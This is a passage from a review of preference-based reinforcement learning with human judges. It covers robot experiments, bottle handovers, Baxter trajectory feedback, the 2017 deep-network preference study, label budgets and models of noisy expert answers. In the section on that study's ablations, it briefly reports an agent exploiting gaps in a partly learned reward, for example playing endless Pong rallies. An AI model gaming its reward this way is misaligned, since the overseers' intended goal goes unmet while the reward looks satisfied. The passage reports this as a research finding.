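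In one of the five runs, the expert made a mistake at the third answer. The weight for "nothing in sight" rose above the other 15 and misled the robot, but it recovered one round later. The authors also found in their logs that an expert had preferred a trajectory that spent much less time at the target, and they attribute a dip in average performance at the sixth answer to this error. That timing doesn't fit well with a mistake at the third answer and a recovery at the fourth, so there may have been two mistakes. The authors could recognise an error only because they knew the goal, and they seem to have searched the logs because performance had dropped, so they may have missed less harmful errors. One recovery is also little evidence of how well the robot copes with frequent mistakes, which they studied separately with a noisy simulated expert.

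A program could have judged these runs by counting the time spent in the goal state. Using a person also tested several things that a program would have skipped, because the expert had to judge the robot from the outside, remember the best earlier run, answer through the robot's sensors and carry the robot back after every run. In *Robotic modelling of the teacher’s values and mistakes*, a talk about this work, Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2013) note that long demonstrations are boring to watch.

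### Who taught the Nao?

*Programming by Feedback*, a 2014 paper from the same group, used a program instead of a person to answer the questions in three of its four tasks. The fourth used a real Nao robot, 58 cm tall, which had to reach a target state such as a raised hand.

Akrour and colleagues estimated the Nao's transition probabilities from 1,000 random movements. The robot had three actions, and each demonstration was ten actions long and began from a fixed position. On average over five runs, the robot needed 10 answers to learn to reach the target with 13 states, and 24 answers with 20 states.

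The larger version was harder partly because its target was at least ten actions away, compared with five in the smaller version. A ten-action demonstration could therefore reach the target only if every action was right. Most of the early comparisons must have been between two demonstrations that failed to reach it.

The paper doesn't say who gave the answers. Its conclusion mentions "teaching simple behaviors in a matter of minutes", which suggests a person. The small number of runs, compared with 21 or 48 for the simulated tasks, also suggests a person, but a slow physical robot would explain that equally well. The Nao experiment is good evidence that the algorithm works on real hardware, but it shouldn't count as evidence about human judgement without confirmation that a person was the judge.

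### Handing over a bottle

The bottle handover is a better test of human judgement, because a program could not easily have replaced the person. *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* (Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee, 2016) describes the project, which the survey by Wirth and colleagues lists under 2015. A robot arm with a three-fingered hand held out a 1.5-litre bottle of water, and a person walked up, took it and judged the handover. The person felt the robot's behaviour as well as seeing it, including any resistance when the fingers opened too late.

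Seven numbers determined the robot's behaviour. Two set the distances at which the robot started and stopped tracking the person's hand with its camera. Four set how stiffly the arm resisted being pushed or turned, and one set how readily the fingers let go. The starting values were chosen to give a firm grip, so that the robot wouldn't drop the bottle even before it had learned anything. The robot could adjust all seven numbers to the speed of the approaching hand, which was usually between 0.1 and 1 metre per second.

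After each handover, the person either compared it with another one or rated it from 1 to 10. The agent combined both kinds of feedback in one model of the reward R. For comparisons, it assumed that the person prefers handover i to handover j with probability

Φ((Rᵢ − Rⱼ) / (√2 σₚ)),

where σₚ measures how noisy the comparisons are. With σₚ = 1, a handover worth 8 beats one worth 7 about 76% of the time. For ratings, the agent assumed that the person reports Rᵢ plus some random error. The ratings are needed to put R on the 1-to-10 scale, because comparisons depend only on differences. People mostly gave ratings when a handover was very good or very bad, which may be when a number is easiest to give.

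The robot collected feedback on 40 handovers before its first policy update and on 10 more before each later one. Over five repetitions of the procedure, the average estimated reward rose from 6.8 to about 8. After learning, the arm turned more easily, which let the bottle line up with the person's hand. For a faster hand, the arm also became much less stiff in the direction that carries the bottle's weight. The fingers stayed closed until the person supported at least 80% of the weight, up from half. In handovers to a slow-moving hand, people liked transfers that took 0.4 to 0.6 seconds and disliked those of one or two seconds, in which the robot was slow to let go.

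The paper says only that "a small number of people" took part, and it doesn't report how many comparisons and how many ratings they gave. The survey states that performance levelled off after 80 policy updates, which would have taken 830 handovers per repetition, with 40 for the first update and 10 for each of the others. Kupcsik and colleagues plot performance against the number of handovers, so the survey probably means 80 handovers, or five updates.

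The rise from 6.8 to 8 is also uncertain, because both figures are estimates from the model that the robot was trained on, and the paper reports no blind comparison of the old and new settings by new people. The recorded forces are more independent evidence. In the examples shown, the handovers people preferred had lower forces and less jerk.

Later work compared handovers directly in user studies. In *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on 1,000 handovers between people and added preference learning. Users found the handover faster and more comfortable when the robot adapted to their movements than when it assumed they were standing still. This supports dynamic handovers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of preference learning.

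### Choosing and correcting a robot's movements

Jain, Wojcik and colleagues at Cornell University ran the most informative of the early user studies. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (2013), they taught a two-armed robot called Baxter to move groceries at a checkout. For example, it had to keep a knife away from people and carry heavy items around fragile ones rather than over them. The paper covers 16 such tasks, and its successor, *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016), adds 35 household tasks on another robot, the PR2.

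The user could give feedback in two ways. In re-ranking, the robot's planner generated several trajectories, a simulator showed them in order of predicted score, and the user clicked on the first one that was better than the top one. The user could also correct one point along the robot's path. On Baxter, the user moved the arm to a better position by hand, and on the PR2, the user dragged the point on a screen. A correction didn't have to be perfect, but it gave the robot a trajectory that it might never have proposed.

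The robot treats both kinds of feedback as a preference for the user's trajectory ȳ over its own trajectory y, and it updates its weights by a simple rule:

w ← w + φ(ȳ) − φ(y),

where φ is the list of features. If the user moves the knife further from a vase of flowers, the feature for that distance is larger in ȳ than in y, and its weight goes up.

People designed those features carefully. Of the 75 that describe the trajectory as a whole, 27 cover the arm's posture, 28 the tilt and shaking of the object, and 20 its distance from surfaces and from the goal. Others cover pairs of object properties, such as a liquid passing over something electronic. With the six properties in the papers' example, these add 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 features. The researchers also told the robot which objects had which properties, so a user who wanted it to keep water away from a laptop didn't have to teach it what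 a liquid was or that distance mattered.

Jain and colleagues prove that the robot can learn without seeing a perfect demonstration. Let α be the fraction of the possible improvement that the user's feedback achieves on average. If the user's true score is a weighted sum of the features, then after T rounds the average gap in score between the robot's trajectory and the best one is at most a constant divided by α√T, plus a term for feedback that falls short of α. The bound shrinks at the same rate in T whether feedback is perfect (α = 1) or imperfect, but with α = 0.1 the robot may need 100 times as many rounds to reach the same bound as with perfect feedback.

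The 2,100 scored trajectories that the survey mentions are test data. An expert rated them from 1 to 5, about 60 for each of the 35 household tasks, and rated another 1,300 for the grocery tasks. The researchers used these scores to check whether the robot ranked good trajectories highest, and never gave the scores to the learning algorithm.

Their main measure, nDCG@1, is the expert's score for the robot's top-ranked trajectory divided by the score of the best one available. Averaged over the first 20 rounds of feedback, it was 0.85 on the household tasks, compared with 0.44 for a planner with hand-coded preferences. If the best trajectory scores 5, these figures correspond to scores of 4.25 and 2.2. On the grocery tasks, the averages were 0.89 and 0.57. The survey calls this measure a "ranking error", which is misleading because higher values are better.

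It is less clear who supplied the feedback in these tests. The 2016 paper describes a "user" who clicks on trajectories, but a program could have generated the clicks from the expert's scores, and repeating 20 rounds by hand for each task and algorithm would have been tedious. The separate user study is therefore stronger evidence about human feedback.

In that study, five undergraduates trained Baxter and two trained the PR2. None was associated with the research. Each worked through 10 tasks of increasing difficulty and gave feedback until satisfied with the robot's top-ranked trajectory. On Baxter, this took an average of about three re-rankings, two corrections and 5.5 minutes per task. Users corrected the arm more often on the harder tasks, so the results don't show that comparisons alone would have been enough.

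The users also scored the results from 1 to 5. On Baxter, they gave their own trajectories an average of 3.8 and those trained by others 3.6. The paper reports an average difference of 0.6 and concludes that preferences varied slightly between users. But that average counts differences in either direction as positive, and two of the five users scored other people's trajectories higher than their own. One of them gave their own work only 3.0, although they had stopped training because they were satisfied. With so few users, the scores are weak evidence that people wanted different things from the robot.

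The evidence that the users and the expert disagreed is somewhat better. The researchers trained a second ranking method, Oracle-svm, directly on the expert's scores. Two of the five Baxter users gave its trajectories low marks, and the researchers suggest that these users' preferences may have differed from the expert's. On average, users needed about five rounds of feedback to get a better result than Oracle-svm, the same number as in the tests on scored trajectories. If a program did supply the feedback in those tests, this is one of the few cases from the period in which simulated and human judges led to similar learning speeds.

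### Driving, rough terrain and a wheel

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues applied preference learning to driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). Driving suits comparisons well because, as Sadigh and colleagues point out, people find it difficult to demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre or to say how much reward it should get.

Like some of the earlier agents, this agent keeps a probability distribution over the weights of the reward function. It looks for the question whose answer will remove the most of that distribution. It constructs the two trajectories for each question instead of choosing them from an existing collection, so it can ask about situations that no earlier run contained.

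In a driving simulation, this method learned the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't construct new trajectories. In a later user study, the learned rewards were similar across participants. The participants may have agreed about good driving, or the hand-designed features may have been too coarse to record their differences. If drivers' tastes differed mostly in something the features left out, further questions about the same features wouldn't reveal it.

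Zucker and colleagues used preferences between states in their terrain project, and Gritsenko and Berenson used preferences between trajectories for unhanging a wheel. Neither project adds much to the evidence from human judgements. Wirth and colleagues classify both methods in their survey, but their account of applications lists them only in a table, without the number of judges or comparisons. Both methods relied on a planner with a model of the robot's environment and on features defined in advance.

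The wheel project's utility function was a decision tree instead of a weighted sum, so it could represent a rule such as "speed matters only near an obstacle". To fit the tree, Gritsenko and Berenson first had to turn the preferences into a ranking with numbered levels. Wirth and colleagues object that this either invents distances between the levels or, if the levels are treated as unordered classes, loses much of the information.

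### Chess comments and dialogue ratings

Wirth and Fürnkranz turned the symbols in annotated chess games into preferences. The survey illustrates this with a position in which Black has to reply to a strong move by White. The annotator marks one reply as dubious, another as a mistake and a third as a losing move. These marks give three action preferences, since the dubious move is better than both of the others and the mistake is better than the losing move. The annotator also marks the positions that follow. If one gives White a slight advantage and another a decisive one, White should prefer the second and Black the first.

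The program used these preferences to fit the weights of its 15 features and played whichever legal move led to the best-scoring position. With 2.12 million preferences, it played nearly as well as a program with a near-optimal hand-written scoring function.

One annotated position can yield many pairs, so nobody had to answer 2.12 million questions. The judgements have an advantage over those in the e-puck experiment because the annotators had no stake in whether the algorithm succeeded and didn't know how it worked.

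The program could learn only from the comparisons that the annotators had chosen to make. Suppose it had a poor estimate of how much a safe king is worth compared with an extra pawn. An agent with access to a live expert could construct two positions that differ only in those respects and have the expert compare them. The chess program could only search the database for a similar pair, and the annotators had no reason to comment on one. Professional players also rarely give away a queen for nothing, so their games contain few of the positions that a beginner or a half-trained program would get into. These gaps and noise are likely reasons the program needed so many preferences.

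Sugiyama and colleagues applied a similar idea to numerical ratings of dialogues, treating a conversation rated 5, for example, as preferred to one rated 3. Wirth and colleagues report that the resulting system did better than standard reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning.

Converting ratings into pairs can make a dataset look much larger than it is, since 100 rated conversations form up to 4,950 pairs but contain only 100 human judgements. The conversion also discards the size of each difference, so 5 against 1 becomes the same preference as 5 against 4. Discarding it may be sensible if people use the scale inconsistently, because the order of two ratings by the same person is probably more reliable than the gap between them. This helps less when the ratings come from different people, since one person's 3 may be another's 4. As with chess, the system could choose which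 pairs to form but couldn't get an opinion on a conversation that nobody had rated.

### How far a few judges can be trusted

The table below lists the live studies reported in enough detail to compare. The totals are estimates based on the averages and numbers of runs in the papers.

| Study | Judges | Answers | Designed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, e-puck | The authors | 5 to reach the target; about 35 in total | 16 states, 5 actions, transition probabilities |
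| Akrour and colleagues, Nao | Not stated | 10 or 24 per run; about 170 in total | 13 or 20 states, 3 actions |
| Kupcsik and colleagues, handover | "A small number of people" | At least 40 before the first update; total not reported | 7 control settings with safe starting values |
| *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, user study | 7 undergraduates | About 5 per task; about 370 in total | 75 trajectory features, plus object properties |

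Even without the Nao, these experiments show that preference-based learning can work with a person as the judge, which simulated experts could not have shown. People noticed the differences that mattered, put up with clumsy ways of answering, and kept answering long enough to improve a real robot. In each case, though, other people had already found a compact description of the task, and the judges' answers only adjusted the numbers in it. The studies therefore don't show that human answers can make up for a poor description, or would be enough for a robot learning from raw camera images.

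These results provide much less evidence about how often the method would work. The e-puck reached its target in all five runs, but if the true success rate were only 55%, five successes in a row would still happen about one time in 20. That calculation applies only to further runs with the same experts, since repeating the training doesn't add new people.

As experts, the authors were also a poor guide to how an ordinary user would have done. They knew that the robot's utility depended on the time spent in each state, so they knew which differences between two runs it could learn from. A newcomer might have rewarded a smooth approach or a sensible-looking turn, which the 16 states couldn't represent. The authors also knew that an early run in which the robot merely turned towards the target was worth encouraging.

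The undergraduates are closer to ordinary users, but there were only seven of them, and the two who trained the PR2 already knew its software. One of the five Baxter users had early difficulties and took 7.8 minutes per task, while the other four averaged about 5. With a sample of five, the share of all users who would have such difficulties could be from under 1% to about 70%. The average of 5.5 minutes per task is more precise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 7 minutes, but this interval applies only to people like these students. Of the experiments described here, only the 2017 deep-network study, which used paid contractors, reports judgements from a large group of people with no connection to the research.

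Without counts of ratings and comparisons, nobody can work out how much the robot learned from each answer. In the handover study, a rating from 1 to 10 carries up to 3.3 bits of information, while a comparison carries at most one. If performance did level off after 80 handovers, the judges supplied at most 80 bits using only comparisons, or up to 266 using only ratings. The study would be a strong result for preference learning if the judges only compared, but if they only rated, the robot learned from the kind of numerical scores that preferences were supposed to replace.

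## The 2017 deep-network study as a test of the scale limits

The earlier experiments with human judges relied on a compact, hand-made description of the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used no such description for Atari video games, which their agents learned from the pixels on the screen. They also trained simulated robots much more complicated than a mountain car. They represented the utility with a deep neural network, changed how the agent improved its policy, and collected far more answers, so the study tests several of the earlier explanations at once.

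### How the method works

The agent has two neural networks. One is the policy, and the other predicts a reward r̂(o, a) for each observation o and action a. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more predicted reward.
2. The system takes pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks one, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
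3. The system refits the reward network to the answers.

The clips last one to two seconds. The agent doesn't wait for the answers, and it can practise on behaviour that nobody has judged. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, count this among the main benefits of learning the reward separately from the policy.

Let R̂(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A. The response model is

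P(A ≻ B) = exp(R̂(A)) / (exp(R̂(A)) + exp(R̂(B))),

and the reward network is fitted by minimising the cross-entropy loss

loss = −Σ [μ · log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − μ) · log P(B ≻ A)],

where the sum is over all answered pairs, and μ is 1 if the person preferred A, 0 if they preferred B and 0.5 for a tie. "Can't tell" answers are left out.

Suppose the network predicts a total of 1.2 for clip A and 0.2 for clip B. Then P(A ≻ B) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If the person prefers A, the pair adds −log 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss. If the person prefers B, it adds 1.31, and the network has to change more. If the predicted gap were 10 instead of 1, a careless answer of B would add about 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps P between 5% and 95% and the loss from any one answer below about 3.

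The loss depends only on each clip's total predicted reward, so it doesn't determine which step deserved the credit. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) shows that this still affects performance. With 500 simulated labels on ten robot-arm tasks, policies succeeded 78% of the time when they learned from scores for whole clips, and 63% to 67% when they learned from scores for single steps.

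Christiano and colleagues chose questions by training three reward networks on different random samples of the answers. Their system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those for which the networks' predictions varied most. If the three networks put P(A ≻ B) at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair and at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for another, the system would choose the first pair. APRIL's criterion also took into account how good the winner was likely to be. The variance criterion leaves this out, but it is quick to compute and requires no search for a new policy between questions. On some tasks, using it worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

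### Results on simulated robots

The robot experiments covered eight tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, including running with a four-legged robot called Ant, hopping on one leg and, for comparison with earlier work, balancing a pendulum on a cart. People answered 700 queries per task. In separate runs, a simulated expert answered 350, 700 or 1,400 queries, always preferring the clip with the higher true reward.

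With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched agents trained directly on the true reward, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated labels, they did slightly better than those agents. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it gives credit to behaviour that usually comes before a reward.

Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On Ant, human labels worked much better than simulated ones, apparently because people were told to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The instructions may therefore explain the advantage, and a simulated expert that followed the same rule might have done just as well.

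People took three to five seconds per query, so 700 queries took 35 to 58 minutes. The efficiency figures are rough because each human result comes from a single run, while the simulated results are averages over five runs. Also, one of the authors gave the feedback for two of the eight tasks because time was short.

### Results on Atari games

Contractors answered about 5,500 queries on each of seven Atari games. The paper lists 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated labels for these games too, but this looks like a mistake, because it later discusses results with 3,300.

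The simulated labels worked well on some games and poorly on others:

- On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 labels were enough to match or come close to training on the true reward.
- On Seaquest and Qbert, the agents got near that level but learned more slowly.
- On SpaceInvaders and Breakout, they improved a lot but never caught up.
- On Enduro, a racing game, they had difficulty learning to pass other cars.

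On most games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Human labels did worst on Qbert, where the agent never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues think short clips of this game may be too confusing to judge. On Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than both the agent trained on simulated labels and the same type of learning algorithm trained on the true reward. An agent that drives at random seldom passes a car, so it learns little from the game's own reward, but people also rewarded progress towards passing one.

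The paper puts the human time at up to five hours per task. At three to five seconds each, 5,500 answers would take 4.6 to 7.6 hours, so five hours is near the low end of that range. The paper estimates that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* also reports training three behaviours for which the researchers had no reward function. A hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 queries, and a two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800, each in under an hour of human time. In Enduro, an agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300 queries. Of the study's experiments, these came closest to the problem that preference learning is meant to solve, but the researchers answered all the queries themselves, and the evidence of success is a set of videos.

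### Which limits fell and which grew

The Atari experiments clearly reduced the need for hand-made features. The reward network took four screen images of 84 × 84 pixels as input, and the layer sizes given in the paper imply at least 60,000 weights. The 5,500 answers, at one bit each, could not have determined all of those weights, but as in the earlier kernel experiments, the agent only needed a reward that led to good play.

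The 2017 study also used a policy far larger than the survey's limit of about 100 weights for direct policy search. Its Atari policy used the design of DeepMind's 2015 game-playing network, which has about 1.7 million weights. The study's algorithms learn from the predicted reward at every step instead of from one score per run.

Christiano and colleagues also dropped the requirement that the trajectories being compared start in the same state. They told the contractors to judge only what happened in the clip, not how the agent had got there. This seems to have worked well enough, though perhaps not perfectly.

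Christiano and colleagues report using about two orders of magnitude more comparisons than Akrour's experiments did. They estimate that human time grew by less than one order of magnitude, because Akrour's experts compared whole trajectories.

Dependence on simulators grew even more. Each Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play at 15 steps a second, whereas the bicycle experiment of 2016 had used 12,500 steps. People saw clips covering about 0.55% of the Atari agent's experience, which is a large saving in human effort only if the rest is easy to generate, as it would not be on a physical robot.

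Evaluation still relied on known rewards, except for the three new behaviours. The contractors' instructions described the goal in some detail. For the hopping robot, for example, the first priority was that its centre should move to the right, and the centre's height broke ties. A person following these instructions applies an outcome rule much like the ones in APRIL, but judges by eye instead of using exact measurements. The results show that people can apply such a rule to thousands of short clips, but they are weaker evidence about goals that nobody can put into words.

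Christiano and colleagues took unusual care to keep the environment from revealing the goal. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens and removed the signals that a run had ended because the robot had fallen or the player had died. These precautions make it much more likely that the agents learned the task from the labels.

### What the study cannot attribute to one change

Christiano and colleagues changed the utility representation, the policy optimiser and the number of labels at the same time. They did not combine a linear utility with their new optimiser, or a neural reward with an evolution strategy, and they varied the number of labels only within the new system. They removed parts of the method one at a time, but only with simulated labels, and none of these tests went back to an older design.

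Comparing the agents trained on simulated labels with those trained on the true reward helps a little to identify what limited performance, since both used the same kind of optimiser. On Breakout, the agents trained on the true reward did better, so the main difficulty was learning the reward. On Enduro, the optimiser did badly even with the true reward, so exploration limited performance.

The robot tasks probably did not need a neural reward. Christiano and colleagues note that the true rewards were all second-degree polynomials of the inputs, and that a simpler method could have learned them. The hopping robot has 14 inputs (11 observations and 3 actions), which give 119 linear and quadratic terms. By the earlier estimate of 3.3 perfect comparisons per dimension, about 390 well-chosen answers would locate the weights, and the agents had 700. A linear utility with these 119 features might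 have done as well, in which case the better optimiser and the extra labels explain the robot results. On Atari, however, a weighted sum of raw pixels would almost certainly have failed.

One of the study's ablations supports the older methods. When the agent received all its labels at the start of training, it learned only part of the reward and then exploited the gaps. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. Larger networks therefore didn't remove the need to keep collecting labels as the agent's behaviour changed.

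### How many labels deep methods need now

In a 2024 talk, Akrour said that deep methods need 500 or more judgements for control tasks, a number he called unrealistic. He said this was orders of magnitude more than the older methods needed when they generated their own queries. The older tasks were also much easier, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase is due to deep networks.

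Akrour attributes part of the problem to compromises that Christiano's group made to scale the method. The agent picks its questions from behaviour it has already produced, which may not be varied enough. An ensemble of only three networks may measure uncertainty poorly. Choosing pairs by disagreement may also waste questions on parts of the reward that a good policy never needs. He cites a 2024 method by Hu and colleagues that picked random pairs from the agent's most recent behaviour, used a single reward network and outperformed the methods it was compared with. Akrour also objects that several contractors shared the labelling, which is unsuitable if the agent should adapt to one person.

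Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that 500 is a reasonable figure for robot-arm tasks learned from scratch, but too high for some others.

| Study | Tasks | Comparisons per task | Source | Additional help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PB²* (2025) | Two small navigation tasks | 4 to 20 | Simulated expert | – |
| Luu and colleagues, basic method | Simulated walking and hopping | 50 to 100 | Mostly simulated expert | Recorded behaviour |
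| Luu and colleagues, basic method | Simulated robot arm | About 1,000 | Simulated expert | Recorded behaviour |
| Taranovic and colleagues | Simulated robot arm | 50 or 500 | Simulated expert; 50 from each of ten people on two tasks | Recorded behaviour |
| *Residual Reward Models* (2025) | Opening a window in simulation | 400 | Five volunteers | Hand-written starting reward |
| Nabail and colleagues | Simulated robot arm, ten tasks | 500 to 10,000 | Simulated expert | – |

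The largest budgets are in *UBP2* by Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who describe them as common in the literature. They used 500 labels for closing a door and 10,000 for hammering. Averaged over training, their method succeeded 98% of the time at closing the door but only 30% at hammering, so even 10,000 error-free labels don't guarantee success.

The figures of 50 to 100 and about 1,000 are the numbers of labels a basic method needed to match training on the task's own reward, and they come from Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The agents in that paper learned from a fixed set of recordings that already contained some good behaviour, which makes a low label count less impressive. In the tests by Taranovic and colleagues, agents with 50 labels succeeded about 51% of the time, compared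 with 46% for agents that only imitated the recorded behaviour. With 500 labels, the rates were 78% and 57%.

The lowest label counts on harder tasks depend on other sources of data. Luu and colleagues used a network trained on videos of everyday human activity to judge which clips looked alike, then used those similarities to extend 10 real labels to thousands of unlabelled pairs. The resulting agents scored about as well as agents trained on the true reward. A real robot arm trained with 5 human labels lifted a banana in eight out of ten attempts, compared with five out of ten without the inferred labels. Ten attempts are too few to be sure of the difference, and the robot also had 50 recorded demonstrations, half of them successful.

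*Residual Reward Models* starts from a hand-written reward and uses preferences to correct it. With 400 human answers, its method learned the window-opening task faster than PEBBLE, a standard deep method from 2021 that performed poorly with so few answers. But the volunteers saw each clip's cumulative reward displayed above it, so their answers were not fully independent of the known reward.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) returns to a linear utility over a small feature space, but a network now learns the features from data. The agent first learns a few hundred features from recordings without rewards or preferences. It then uses preferences to look for a direction in that space, much as the agents of 2011 and 2012 did, and also fine-tunes the features.

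Simulators can also be learned from data. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) train a network on recorded drives to predict what a racing car will see next. A person drives in this learned simulator for a few minutes, then compares clips from those drives and gives reasons for each choice. The agent can therefore learn that crashing is bad without crashing a car. For now, the "real" car is itself in a video game, and they still score the agent with a known reward.

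## Human noise and inconsistency that simulated experts left untested

Researchers knew from the start that a person who compares hundreds of clips will get some of them wrong, and several early papers tested their algorithms on simulated experts that made mistakes. Those mistakes were nearly always random errors in applying a fixed goal. People also decline to choose, change their minds and judge things that the reward doesn't measure, and random errors don't simulate any of this behavior.

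### Five models of an expert's answers

A response model gives the probability P that the expert prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂. It usually depends on the gap between their utilities, z = U(τ₁) − U(τ₂). Five models cover most of the literature:

- *Error-free*: P is 1 if z is positive and 0 if z is negative.
- *Constant error*: the expert picks the worse trajectory with a fixed probability ε, however large the gap. The tests in *TREND* (2025), a recent method for learning from unreliable labels, still use this model and flip 20%, 30% or 40% of a simulated expert's answers.
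- *Gaussian*, or probit: P = Φ(z / (√2σ)), as if the expert misjudged each utility by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. The bottle-handover study used this model.
- *Logistic*, or Bradley–Terry: P = 1 / (1 + exp(−βz)), where a larger β means a more reliable expert. The 2017 deep-network study combined it with a 10% chance of a random answer, which amounts to a constant error of 5%.
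- *Linear*: P = 1/2 + z/(2δ) as long as the gap is smaller than δ in either direction. For larger gaps the expert never errs. Akrour and colleagues introduced this model in 2013.

In the linear model, δ is the smallest gap that the expert can always see. For a gap of z = 0.1, an expert with δ = 0.5 answers correctly with probability 1/2 + 0.1/1, or 60%, and one with δ = 0.25 with probability 1/2 + 0.1/0.5, or 70%.

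The table below sets every model except the error-free one to 70% at a gap of 0.1 and compares them at other gaps.

| Utility gap | Constant error | Gaussian | Logistic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 70% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 85% | 84% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 99.6% | 98.6% | 100% |

A constant error is the least realistic, because it makes the expert as likely to misjudge a crash as a near tie. The other three models hardly differ for close pairs, but they differ in how a blatant mistake affects the agent's beliefs. Suppose the expert prefers a run that scores 0.5 lower under the true utility. When the agent updates its beliefs, a constant error multiplies the probability of the true utility by 0.3, the logistic model by 0.014 and the Gaussian model by 0.004. The linear model multiplies it by zero, so the agent permanently rules out the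 true utility.

### What one wrong answer does

If an expert errs independently one time in ten, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. For 40 answers, it is about 1.5%. An agent that treats every answer as correct will therefore usually accept at least one wrong answer over sequences of this length.

The damage from a wrong answer depends on when it occurs. Suppose the agent has to find a single weight between 0 and 1, whose true value is 0.3, by halving the range with each question. It first asks whether the weight is above 0.5, and the expert wrongly says yes. The agent discards everything below 0.5. Every later answer is correct and places the weight in the lower half of the remaining range, so the agent closes in on 0.5 and never gets nearer to 0.3 than that. No two answers contradict each other, so the agent has no way to detect the mistake. If the only mistake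 had been on the tenth question, the final estimate would have been off by at most 0.001.

When questions overlap more, a wrong answer may contradict several right ones, so that no set of weights satisfies them all. Most early algorithms could handle this. The ranking support vector machine adds a penalty for each violated answer rather than requiring weights that satisfy every answer. The 2016 model-free algorithm combined a strict rule with a logistic one, which has a weight of 1/n when the agent has n answers, according to the survey by Wirth and colleagues. A utility that contradicts an answer therefore keeps at most 2.5% of its probability when there are 20 answers, and at most 1.25% when there are 40.

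Another remedy is to ask every question three times and take the majority answer. With a 10% error rate, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. This raises the chance of getting all 20 questions right from 12% to 57%, but requires 60 answers instead of 20. It also works only if the mistakes are independent. Someone who misjudges a clip because the camera angle hides part of it will probably misjudge it the same way three times.

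### The 2013 grid-world experiment

The main evidence that early researchers considered noise is the 2013 paper in which Akrour and colleagues introduced the linear model. They studied what happens when the agent misjudges how reliable the expert is.

The agent doesn't know δ. It could assume that δ is the same for every answer, but then one large mistake would distort everything else. If the expert gets a gap of 0.4 wrong, δ must be more than 0.4, and at that value a correct answer to a gap of 0.1 has a probability of at most 62.5%. The true utility then looks like a poor explanation of answers that were mostly right. Akrour and colleagues therefore let δ vary from one answer to the next, anywhere between 0 and a maximum M. Averaging over δ gives

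P = 1/2 + (z / 2M) · (1 + ln(M / |z|)) for gaps smaller than M.

When two options differ by 0.1, the expert picks the better one 88% of the time with M = 1/4, but only 67% of the time with M = 1.

The test was a grid world with 25 states. The agent started in the middle and had to reach the top right corner, and each move failed half the time. The true utility was 1 in the corner and fell to 1/256 far from it. The simulated expert's M was 1/4, 1/2 or 1. The agent assumed one of the same three values, never smaller than the expert's, which gave six combinations. Akrour and colleagues ran each combination 21 times, with up to 60 answers per run.

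The expert's real competence mattered most. An agent that badly underrated a good expert (true M = 1/4, assumed M = 1) learned faster than an agent that correctly rated a mediocre expert (M = 1/2).

Distrust still did harm, part of which was surprising. The same expert made more mistakes when the agent trusted it less, and the formula helps to explain why. Suppose the agent is deciding between two utilities, one that puts run A ahead by 0.1 and one that puts run B ahead by the same amount. If it trusts the good expert, a single answer shifts the odds by a factor of 7.6. If it assumes M = 1, the same answer shifts them by a factor of only 2, so it needs about three answers to learn as much. Meanwhile, it keeps showing the expert mediocre runs, which are hard to tell apart. At a gap of 0.02, even the good expert is right only 64% of the time. The extra mistakes slow the agent down further,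 while an agent that trusts a good expert soon produces runs that are easy to compare. For the same reason, Akrour and colleagues consider the first few questions the most delicate stage.

This is a real insight about noise, and it would have been hard to get from people because an experimenter can't set a person's competence to 1/4. But the experiment did not test an agent that overestimates a poor expert's competence. That error is arguably more dangerous, since the agent then treats any mistake over a gap larger than its assumed M as impossible. The simulated expert also answered by the same formula the agent assumed, as in other experiments with matched models, and all its mistakes were random. The e-puck operator's mistake was a human one, but one mistake is little evidence of what kinds people make.

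### Ties and options that nobody can rank

Most of the algorithms assume that the expert prefers exactly one of any two trajectories, which Wirth and colleagues call the total order assumption. It fails, for example, when two mountain cars never leave the bottom of the valley, because neither trajectory is better. If the expert has to choose anyway, the choice is random, but the agent may treat it as a real preference. Recording a tie would be more useful, because a tie shows that the two utilities are close.

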